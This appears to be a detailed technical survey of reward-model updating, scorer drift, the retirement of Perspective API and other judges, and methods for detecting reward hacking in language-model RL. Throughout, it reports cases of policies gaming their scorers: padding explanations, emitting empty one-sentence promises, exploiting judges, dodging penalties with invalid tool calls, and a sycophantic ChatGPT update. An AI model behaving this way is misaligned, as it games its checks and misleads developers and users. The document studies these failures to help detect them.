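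For example, suppose that after rescaling, one scorer gives half the responses a score of −1 and the other half a score of 1. A second scorer gives 90% of the responses a score of −1/3 and the remaining 10% a score of 3. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them is 0.28 with the kernel *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−(*a* − *b*)²/2).

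In the experiments, the distance between the training scorer and the gold scorer fell at first as the policy trained, then rose again in every round once the policy had drifted far enough. It rose fastest in the first round. This suggests that even the later reward models were less reliable on responses far from their training data, although the average scores had moved closer together.

A low MMD is weak evidence that two scorers agree, because MMD compares only the overall distributions of scores, not which response received which score. If one scorer gives four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives the same responses 4, 3, 2 and 1, the distributions are identical even though the scorers rank every pair of responses in opposite order. Rescaling the scores also removes any difference between the scorers' averages.

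The team also considered whether the loop would eventually settle. They call a reward model stable if, after a policy has trained against it, retraining on that policy's responses gives the same reward model again. A theorem from performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict, guarantees steady progress towards a stable reward model under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition because it can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in probability, so the loop may still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

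### Restarting or continuing

Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for the policy in each new round: the base policy, the latest policy, and a weighted average of the latest policy's weights and the weights it had started from. Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the latest weights over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that used the same data but restarted from the base policy each round kept improving. Averaging the weights led to steady improvement overall, but the seeds that had over-optimised most didn't recover.

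The team attributes the failure to falling entropy, meaning the policy's responses had become less varied. If a policy has almost stopped producing good responses, even a perfect scorer has few to reward.

The drift penalty can also preserve old errors. Suppose the second round starts from the first round's policy, π₁, and measures drift from there. The ideal policy is then

$$\pi_2(y)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y)\,e^{r_2(y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{(r_1(y)+r_2(y))/\beta}$$

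If the second round penalises drift from the first round's policy, the policy in effect optimises the sum of the two scorers, so the first scorer's errors keep their full effect even if the second scorer is perfect. Measuring drift from the base policy instead leaves only the second scorer's reward, *r*₂, in the exponent of the optimal policy. The penalty can't explain much of the failure in Wolf and colleagues' runs, though, because their penalty coefficient β was 0.0001, at which 200 nats of drift reduces the reward by only 0.02 points.

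Restarting means that each round must relearn what the last one learned, and the policy can move only as far as a single run takes it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a compromise for long runs with an unchanged scorer. Extending one run caused a sudden drop in the policy's validation scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. The team restored stability by making the current policy the new reference point for the drift penalty and clearing the optimiser's stored state. By the formula above, two rounds run this way with the same scorer have the same ideal result as one round with half the β, so each reset also loosens the limit on drift.

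### Updating a scorer with written feedback

Wolf and colleagues used small models and labels that recorded only which of two responses was better. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used larger models and more detailed labels. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan alignment research experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert scored each response from 0 to 100 and wrote a critique of it. The training scorer was a weaker grader built from the same model as the policy.

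Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton measured each cheaper method by the share of this gain it recovered. The table shows the results for stories.

| How the scorer learned from the expert | Expert-graded responses | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | none for training | 8% |
| Rewritten rubrics | about 3,000 in total | up to 35% |
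| Critiques and scores | 3,000 at first, 1,500 per update | about 80% |
| Critiques and scores | 20,000 at first, 10,000 per update | 100% |

Ye and Benton also trained a scorer on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as in the last row. Each update brought its judgements back into line with the expert's, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time. The scorers that learned from critiques were much more robust. In the lightest setting, critiques worked as well without scores as with them.

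A critique explains a low score, which probably makes the scorer less likely to rely on some irrelevant feature of bad stories. But the scorers trained with critiques also wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the score-only version output a number directly. The written assessment may explain part of the advantage, since Liu and colleagues' judges were also easier to exploit when they scored responses without reasoning.

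Rewriting the rubric needed far less expert feedback, but rewrites after the first added little. By then the grader was giving the policy's stories nearly the maximum score, which left little room to distinguish good ones from bad. For the research plans, rewriting the rubric did no better than keeping the original grading prompt.

Like Wolf and colleagues, Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, so in the rubric experiments they had the expert grade about 100 responses every 50 training steps and revised the grader when the expert's scores fell noticeably. They ran only one or two seeds per method, and the exact point of over-optimisation varied between runs.

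### Does the revised scorer work for a new policy?

A revised scorer may be better in general, or it may only correct the faults of the policy it was revised alongside. Training a new policy against the revised scorer can distinguish these cases. Ye and Benton did this with the scorers that had learned from full critiques. New policies recovered the whole gain when trained against the second- or third-round scorer, but not against the first-round scorer, which had seen only the base policy's stories. All three scorers agreed with the expert about equally well while the new policy was near the base policy, but the later two agreed better after several hundred steps of training, when the first was judging unfamiliar stories.

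Revised scorers don't always work when used to train a new policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2023 study by McKinney and colleagues, who found that reward functions learned during training can fail to train a new policy that starts from a different random seed. The 2025 paper repaired faulty reward functions for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response, and new policies trained on the repaired versions performed almost optimally. In the glucose simulation, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the repair process had used.

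Rubrics can be even more closely tied to one run. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) aims to stop judges from awarding points for missing content. When Fan and Yoon deleted the content that a criterion required, GPT-4o-mini still awarded the point in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Their method makes the judge check that the required content is present, and revises the rubric at the end of each training stage. It gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, and uses a language model to propose clearer wording for ambiguous criteria. The method accepts new wording only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on held-out responses and a separate review finds that the requirement is unchanged. Without such checks, the rubric could drift towards whatever the policy already does.

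While training Qwen3-4B, the method revised 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria. The model's accuracy score on the hard HealthBench questions rose from 8.83 to 13.02, while GRPO with a fixed judge reached 10.56. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the update rule, scored slightly higher, at 13.28, without revising the rubric.

Fan and Yoon then trained a new policy with the final rubric from the start. It scored only 9.04, recovering 5.0% of the original gain. On a benchmark of dental X-rays, the final rubric recovered 20.7% of the gain. In both cases the policy also did worse than the one trained by GRPO with a fixed judge. Each result comes from a single seed, but the difference from Ye and Benton's findings has a plausible explanation. Ye and Benton's updates taught the scorer more about which stories were good, whereas Fan and Yoon's also shifted weight towards whatever the current policy was getting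 wrong, and a new policy makes different mistakes.

### Scorers that change at every step

Some methods update the reward model during training instead of between rounds. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) does this at every training step, using the policy's current responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes small updates and also gives the reward model information from inside the policy's network.

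*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) revises the rubric at every step while training a model that searches the web and writes long research reports. GPT-4.1 compares several responses to the same question, along with the documents they drew on, and writes new criteria. Some reward useful information that the old rubric missed, and others penalise habits such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve a citation score. The method discards new criteria on which every response gets the same score and keeps those with the widest spread of scores, since GRPO learns the most from them. A set of initial criteria stays in place throughout.

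Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the rubric. The training score is also hard to interpret when the criteria keep changing. The method drops a newer criterion once every response meets it, so the average training score can fall while the policy improves.

### Revised rewards in ChatGPT and Cursor

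Companies also change their rewards between versions of a product. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

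According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other adjustments, including ones to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and none of the deployment tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the user results and later called this the wrong decision.

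The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the reward used. If users tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model will score higher both in training and in the trial.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. It published no comparison with a model trained without the new reward, so the effect of that reward alone is unknown. The explanation is plausible because an added reward can weaken an existing one whose nominal weight hasn't changed. GRPO, for example, divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. Adding an uncorrelated reward with the same standard deviation as the original increases that of the total by about 41%, which reduces the original reward's contribution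 to each update by about 29%. OpenAI didn't disclose which update rule it used.

Cursor, which makes coding software, revises its rewards while training on data from its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company releases new versions of its Composer model as often as every five hours. At first, the training process discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Ordinary failures lowered the probability of whatever the model had done, but invalid calls carried no penalty, so the model learned to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Another part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, and the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions instead. The team noticed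 that the edit rate was falling and changed the reward again.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. Their argument is more convincing for faults that annoy users, such as a coding assistant's reluctance to edit code. The GPT-4o case suggests that user feedback protects less against faults that users like.

Removing a faulty reward doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour from the next model, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. OpenAI had used a reward to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to favour responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses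 without the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the model's fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Restarting from a base policy can't remove a habit that the base policy has already learned from an earlier model's responses. When employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they immediately noticed goblins in its responses, and OpenAI added a prompt instruction to suppress them.

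## What happens to published results when a scorer is changed or withdrawn?

When a company changes or withdraws a scorer, the scores researchers have already published with it may no longer be comparable with new ones, and nobody can check the published scores. If the researchers also trained a model against the scorer, nobody can repeat the training. Both problems affect research that relied on Perspective API, a toxicity scorer that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw will close on 31 December 2026.

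### What Perspective API scored

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help publishers and online platforms moderate comments. A user sends a short text and receives a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The service is free, covers 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how it became the standard measure of toxicity in research on language models.

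They also found that the score doesn't match the public definition of toxicity, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. The people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic for either reason. A score of 0.8 reflects the model's confidence, scaled as if half of all comments were toxic, rather than the share of readers who would object. Researchers chose their own cut-offs for calling a text toxic, such as 0.5 or 0.7, and often didn't report them.

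Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a version number or a way to request an earlier version. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce them all. Retraining was reasonable, since slurs and coded insults change. But identical requests sent a few months apart could reach different scorers, and the user couldn't tell.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. The company isn't offering direct help with moving to a replacement.

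### The same texts with new scores

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect of retraining by sending old texts to a newer version of Perspective. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. Researchers have a model continue each opening and then score the continuation. The dataset's creators had published Perspective scores for the openings themselves in 2020.

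When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number above the 0.5 cut-off fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% reduction, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The dataset's creators had also chosen the full sentences so that each quarter of the scale contained 25,000. After rescoring, the top quarter had 5,228 and the bottom quarter had 48,600.

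The changes also affected model rankings. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, had scored models as it added them, so its table combined results from different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old, the team rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models. On HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of outputs classified as toxic, 13 models' scores changed and 24 models changed rank. Two OpenAI models were among those that moved. text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first is least toxic, as its score fell from 0.107 to 0.090. text-davinci-002 kept its score of 0.101 but dropped three places because other models moved past it.

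A large change in rank can come from a small change in toxicity score. After rescoring, only 0.018 separated the models in 17th and 34th place (0.083 and 0.101). The least toxic models barely changed rank.

Comparisons also became unreliable when developers of new methods copied older methods' scores from earlier papers. UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, had a published toxicity of 33.2%, the average score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt. A few months later, the same texts scored 23.6%. The baseline scores came from a 2021 paper, and rescoring all the methods together made UDDIA look worse relative to the baselines than its developers had reported.

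Many studies also mix versions by taking the prompts' toxic or non-toxic labels from the 2020 dataset but getting new scores for the continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than they do when both sets of scores come from one version, especially on toxic prompts. The old "toxic" group probably includes thousands of prompts that the newer version scores as harmless, and harmless prompts tend to get harmless continuations.

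### One tool for labelling, filtering and grading

Hartmann and colleagues identified 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 used it mainly as a baseline for research on toxicity detection, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training text. The remaining 18 were critiques.

Researchers used Perspective to label data, trained models on the labels, and then graded the models with Perspective. Developers also used it to remove toxic text from training data. Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English and of content by or about LGBTQ people, so filtering removes too much of both. A model trained on the remaining text will probably produce less of either, and Perspective will give it a better toxicity score as a result.

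When researchers use the same tool to train and grade a model, the tool's scores show the entire gain even if none of it is real. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier studies of Perspective's biases to support their argument, but they didn't measure how much this circularity inflated any particular result.

Before the closure, they archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and recorded the time of each request because there was no version number to record. The archive contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. The archive can't be used to score other texts.

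That limitation matters less for studies that used Perspective only for evaluation, because their models don't depend on it. Researchers can score the saved outputs with another classifier, although the new scores won't be comparable with the old ones. If Perspective supplied the reward, it also shaped the model. The survey doesn't count such models separately.

### Models trained against Perspective

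*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used Perspective scores as the reward for making GPT-2 large less toxic. The method repeatedly samples text from the current policy, scores it, and sorts all the samples so far into five groups by score. The policy learns to write each group's kind of text after a marker for that group, with a KL penalty to limit drift. At test time, it receives the marker for the least toxic group. Perspective also scored the finished policy's output. The most toxic of 25 continuations scored 0.196 on average, compared with 0.527 for the original GPT-2.

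Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, also trained GPT-2 large with Perspective. In one version, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity score of the whole text. In the other, the policy received a reward after each sentence, equal to the score before that sentence minus the score after it:

$$r_j = P(y_1,\ldots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\ldots,y_j)$$

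Here *P* is the Perspective score and *y*₁ to *y*ⱼ are the sentences so far. The sentence rewards add up to the starting score minus the final score, so the two versions differ mainly in when the policy receives the reward. Rewarding each sentence reduced toxicity more, from 0.192 to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the whole-text reward, again as measured by Perspective. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) likewise used 1 minus the Perspective score as its reward and measured toxicity with Perspective.

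The original GPT-2 large scored 0.527 in Lu and colleagues' study, which took the worst of 25 continuations, and 0.192 in Wu and colleagues' study, which took the worst of four. The number of samples probably explains much of the difference. Changes to Perspective could also have contributed, but the two effects can't be separated using the published averages.

Even within *Quark*, the comparison with GPT-2 mixes versions of Perspective. Lu and colleagues took the scores for GPT-2 and four detoxification methods from a 2021 paper, but made their own requests to Perspective between January and May 2022. Old outputs usually score lower when rescored, so Perspective's retraining may account for part of the drop from 0.527 to 0.196. The comparison with PPO, which scored 0.218, is safer because they ran PPO themselves.

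The exact reward behind these policies became unavailable as soon as Jigsaw next updated the model. Until the closure, researchers can at least repeat the experiments with the current version. From January 2027, this is what they can and can't do:

| Task | Possible after the closure? |
|---|---|
| Repeat the toxicity training with Perspective as the reward | No, because each run produces new text that needs scores |
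| Measure new outputs with Perspective | No |
| Check whether Perspective really gave a published score | No, unless the team saved the outputs and their scores |
| Generate text from the trained policy | Yes, if someone kept the weights |
| Measure fluency and variety | Yes, because these measures don't use Perspective |
| Ask people to compare outputs | Yes |
| Train with the same method and another toxicity classifier | Yes, but this produces a different policy |

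Saved scores from the original run wouldn't be enough to repeat the training, because a new run with a different random seed would sample responses that have no scores in the archive. The sentence-level reward also needs scores for unfinished texts.

Other experiments in the same papers are easier to reproduce. *Quark* also trained models to change the sentiment of their writing, using a classifier that anyone can download, and to avoid repetition, using a formula that counts repeated word sequences. Researchers can rerun both with the original reward. Wu and colleagues released the human feedback from their question-answering experiment, so others can retrain the reward models, though the results may vary with the random seed.

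*Quark*'s human evaluation will also remain useful. Annotators rated its text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, which is evidence of a real improvement. DAPT, which fine-tunes a model on non-toxic text, had a much worse Perspective score than *Quark*, 0.428 against 0.196, but annotators preferred each method's text equally often, in 12% of comparisons. The Perspective scores describe the worst of 25 continuations, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Still, the human ratings alone give less reason to prefer *Quark* to DAPT than the Perspective scores do.

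Researchers could train a substitute for Perspective on the archived scores or on Jigsaw's published human-labelled comments. These include about 2 million comments from Civil Comments and 160,000 from Wikipedia. A substitute trained on the archive would imitate the 2026 version, not the one used in *Quark*, and might make different mistakes on a policy's outputs. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its old model versions. If the version from early 2022 still exists, releasing it would restore the original reward.

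### A judge retired during a project

*QUBRIC*'s main results use Claude Sonnet 4 to grade trained policies on several benchmarks, but that judge became unavailable during the project. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the model as deprecated on 14 April 2026 and retired on 15 June. The researchers therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for later experiments and regraded the untrained model for comparison.

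The same untrained model therefore has two scores on PLawBench, the legal reasoning benchmark. The trained policy also appears in both sets of results, with the same training recipe and probably the same weights.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.97 | 62.82 | 8.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.1 | 41.3 | 4.2 |

The untrained model's score fell by about 17 points and the trained policy's by about 22, so the reported gain halved. Because the two scores fell by different amounts, adding 17 points to every new score wouldn't make the old and new sets comparable. Comparing the untrained model's old score with the trained policy's new one would make it look as if training had lowered the score by 12.7 points.

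The effect was much smaller on *QUBRIC*'s shopping benchmark. The policy trained on both kinds of rubric scored 67.81 for overall helpfulness under Sonnet 4 and 68.28 under Sonnet 4.6, and its other two helpfulness scores changed by less than a point. A team that checked only this benchmark might have concluded that the judges were interchangeable.

The shift on PLawBench was also larger than *QUBRIC*'s check against human annotators would suggest. In that check of 100 rubric verdicts, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected only five more responses than Sonnet 4 did. Those verdicts didn't come from PLawBench, and a judge's strictness can vary with the task.

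The researchers say readers should compare scores only within a table, where every score comes from the same judge. Compared this way, the scores show that training helped under both judges. They don't show whether every conclusion from the main results would hold under the new judge. Under Sonnet 4, for example, *QUBRIC* beat a policy trained on the original, unrewritten questions by 6.4 points on PLawBench. The later tables don't include that policy, so its score under Sonnet 4.6 is unknown.

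Losing an evaluation judge is less serious than losing a training scorer. *QUBRIC*'s training judge was Qwen3-235B, whose weights are public, so researchers can still compute the original kind of reward. But one of the four models that wrote reference answers for the training data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was retired in February 2026. To repeat the training exactly, they would need the saved questions and rubrics. (Reproducing a run takes other records too.)

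Other experiments have the same problem. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic notified developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5, which served as the expert in Ye and Benton's experiment on research planning.

### An answer checker that reordered a leaderboard

A new scorer can also show that old results were wrong. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced a faulty answer checker on its public ranking of language models. The old checker graded responses to 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. It required each response to end with a set sentence containing the answer, then converted that answer to a mathematical expression and compared it with the answer key.

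Hugging Face replaced the old checker with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models that developers had submitted. The old checker made errors at every stage. It often failed to find an answer if the model used a different closing sentence than the one it was built to match, or put the answer in a box, as mathematicians often do. It couldn't read many intervals and matrices, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers.

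On average, models gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores nearly tripled, largely because the old checker couldn't parse their boxed answers. The top 20 in mathematics changed substantially, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead. The top four in the overall ranking, which combines several tests, stayed the same, but some models lower down rose by 200 places or more.

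The order of the models changed because the old checker's errors depended on how each model wrote its answers. If the checker had missed the same share of every model's correct answers, the scores would have been too low but the order would have stayed the same. The old ranking partly measured whether a model could follow the required format, a useful skill but not the one the test was meant to measure.

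### Correction and drift

The change to Math-Verify was mostly a correction, because anyone can check the disputed answers. A boxed 5 is correct if the answer key has 5, even if the old checker couldn't find it. The new scores should therefore replace the old ones as measures of mathematical ability, though they are imperfect. Xin's later tests found that Math-Verify still rejects many correct answers after harmless changes in format.

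Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6 was not a correction in this sense. Sonnet 4's verdicts matched the human annotators' in 86 of the 100 cases, and Sonnet 4.6's matched in 81. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the new scores are more accurate. The old scores remain valid as Sonnet 4's verdicts, and combining them with the new scores would require a way to link the two sets.

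Perspective's changes probably mixed corrections with drift, meaning changes in scores without evidence that the new ones are better. Pozzobon and colleagues list some clear improvements. The score for the prompt "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that began by describing arthropods as invertebrates fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Most of the listed prompts whose scores rose contain obvious obscenities that the old version had missed.

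However, these examples may not be typical, because they are the largest changes in each direction. Many of the roughly 10,000 prompts that became non-toxic contain words such as "black", "white" and "sex", and whether such a sentence is toxic can depend on its context and reader. Researchers could estimate how much of the change was correction by asking people to label a random sample of these prompts without seeing either score. They can still do this after the closure, because both sets of scores exist.

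Correcting a scorer doesn't change the policies already trained against it. If the earlier version gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences like the one about the football club, a policy trained against it may have learned to avoid them. Rescoring the policy's outputs with the corrected version wouldn't reveal this, because those sentences would be missing from the outputs.

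## How can a scorer-specific gain be told from a real one?

A team can test the scorer before training, track the policy during training, and afterward have other judges or people compare its answers with the base policy's. The first two checks can show that a gain depends on a particular fault in the scorer, but the team needs an answer key, other judges or people to show that the answers have improved.

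### Testing the scorer before training

The easiest check is to write answers of known quality, including bad ones of the kind a policy might learn to write, and see how the scorer ranks them. This doesn't require a trained policy.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested how well such an audit predicts the results of training. They chose a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that settled the decision, such as the user's role. An explanation earned a high true reward if it cited those features and no others.

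The team wrote explanations for 60 requests, some exact and some padded with irrelevant features. They then calculated each scorer's selection error, the probability that it gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half. One scorer checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision, and its selection error was 0.504, about the same as chance. Another checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. A list of every feature always passes that test, so this scorer overrated padded explanations, and its selection error was 0.208.

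Both scorers failed in training in the way their audits suggested. The first soon gave every response full marks, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Under the second, the training score reached 0.940 while the true reward on held-out requests fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features, and one late explanation cited eight when three settled the decision. Word counts stayed unremarkable, so monitoring only response length would have missed the padding. In ten repeat runs with different software, models and settings, training with the second scorer always gave worse results than training with the exact reward, but the size of the loss varied, so the audit predicts the kind of failure better than its size.

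A language-model judge can be tested with answers that take almost no effort to write, and one that accepts them isn't ready to be used for training. Gupta and Joshi report that judges often accept a response consisting of a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. Averaged over such responses, the acceptance rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

An audit tests only the tricks that its designers thought to include. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) audited process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. One of these, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, barely changed its scores when the researchers reworded solutions, and it resisted token sequences optimised to raise its scores. Yet a policy trained against it reached the maximum reward within 100 steps, with an accuracy of 0%. The policy had learned to output only a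 one-sentence promise to solve the problem step by step. This output earned a high reward because the scorer checks for the first mistake and the sentence contains none.

### Changing one feature and rescoring

A team that suspects a trained policy of exploiting some feature can remove that feature from the policy's answers, keep the content fixed, and score the answers again. For length, this means cutting repetition without cutting any claims. The test needs only the training scorer, a language model to rewrite the answers, and a check that their meaning hasn't changed.

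Tiwari and colleagues also trained a small Qwen policy against a second process reward model, Skywork-1.5B, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then had the trained policy's solutions to the following year's problems reworded. The average score was 0.246 for the base policy, 0.641 for the trained policy, and 0.472 for the trained policy's reworded solutions. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

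The calculation assumes that rewording wouldn't have lowered the base policy's scores. A safer version rewrites both policies' answers. If *B* and *T* are the average scores of the base and trained policies, and *B*′ and *T*′ are the averages after rewriting, the share of the gain that depends on the feature is

$$\frac{(T-T')-(B-B')}{T-B}$$

In the earlier audit, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores a larger Skywork model gave them by 0.02 on average. If the base policy's solutions lost the same amount, the share would be 38% instead of 43%.

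The other 57% of the gain survived the rewording, but it wasn't real either. The policy's accuracy on its training problems never rose above about 4%, while its reward rose past 0.8. Tiwari and colleagues describe its solutions as elaborate but flawed, and rewording a flawed argument doesn't remove the flaws. This test can show that part of a gain depends on a particular feature, but not that the rest is genuine.

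People may like the same features a scorer does, so a scorer's preference for a feature isn't necessarily a mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore compares the scorer's preferences with people's. A language model rewrites a response to strengthen one feature, such as jargon, while keeping the length about the same. People then choose between the two versions in 100 pairs for each feature, and the researchers count how often the scorer disagrees with the human majority. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on a disagreement rate is up to about 10 percentage points, so the test can find a strong bias but not a slight one.

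A team can run these tests only if it knows which feature to suspect. To find one, it can compare responses to the same prompts from early and late in training, as Wang and colleagues' auditing agent did in the planted-bias experiments.

### A check that needs only the policy and the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) develops a check that uses no judge and tests it in a larger experiment that also provides much of the evidence on judge panels.

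A team at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own weighted rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. All four runs had the same training settings. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference scorer. On the untrained model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

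A policy that has fully learned what the rubrics ask for should write much the same answer whether or not it can see the rubric. The self-internalisation gap measures how far it is from doing so. The team puts the rubric *C* in the policy's instructions and samples ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds each response *o* with and without the rubric:

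$$\Delta=\text{average of}\;\big[\ell(o\mid x)-\ell(o\mid x,C)\big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative because the policy generated the responses with the rubric in its context. For example, if a response averages −0.5 per token with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4, so a typical token is about two-thirds as probable without the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being given the rubric.

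In all four runs, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, both peaked in mid-run, while the training score kept rising until the end or close to it. A team could therefore stop training, or choose a checkpoint, when the gap peaks. The gap and the panel's score also had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 within each run, but this is weaker evidence, because any two curves that rise early in a run and then level off will correlate strongly.

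Early stopping made little difference in these experiments. The researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Across the three sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of panel score on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by the training score. Choosing by the gap would help more in a run that deteriorated badly.

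The gap could also close because the policy's answers with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade the rubric-assisted answers from both weak-judge runs and found no decline. These answers were also far better than any the trained policy gave without the rubric. On the medical prompts, even the untrained model scored 0.75 when shown the rubric, while the trained policy never scored above 0.38 without it.

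Teams can't use this check with a reward model that has no written criteria. The check also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because a policy that has perfectly learned a bad rubric will still have a gap near zero.

### A panel of other judges

A panel costs more because several expensive models must grade the policy's responses at every checkpoint, but it can identify the criteria on which the training judge was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade responses to 300 test prompts per subject every 25 training steps, using the same rubrics as the training judge.

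They summarise the disagreements with an exploitation rate. It covers only newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marks as met now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. The rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

$$E=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Each criterion has a weight *w*. *N* is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. The table shows five invented criteria for a question about a sprained ankle.

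| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel judges who credit it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises resting the ankle | 5 | not met | met | 3 |
| Names two signs of a fracture | 3 | not met | met | 0 |
| Says how long to apply ice | 2 | not met | met | 1 |
| Explains how to bandage the ankle | 4 | met | met | 0 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 4 | not met | not met | 0 |

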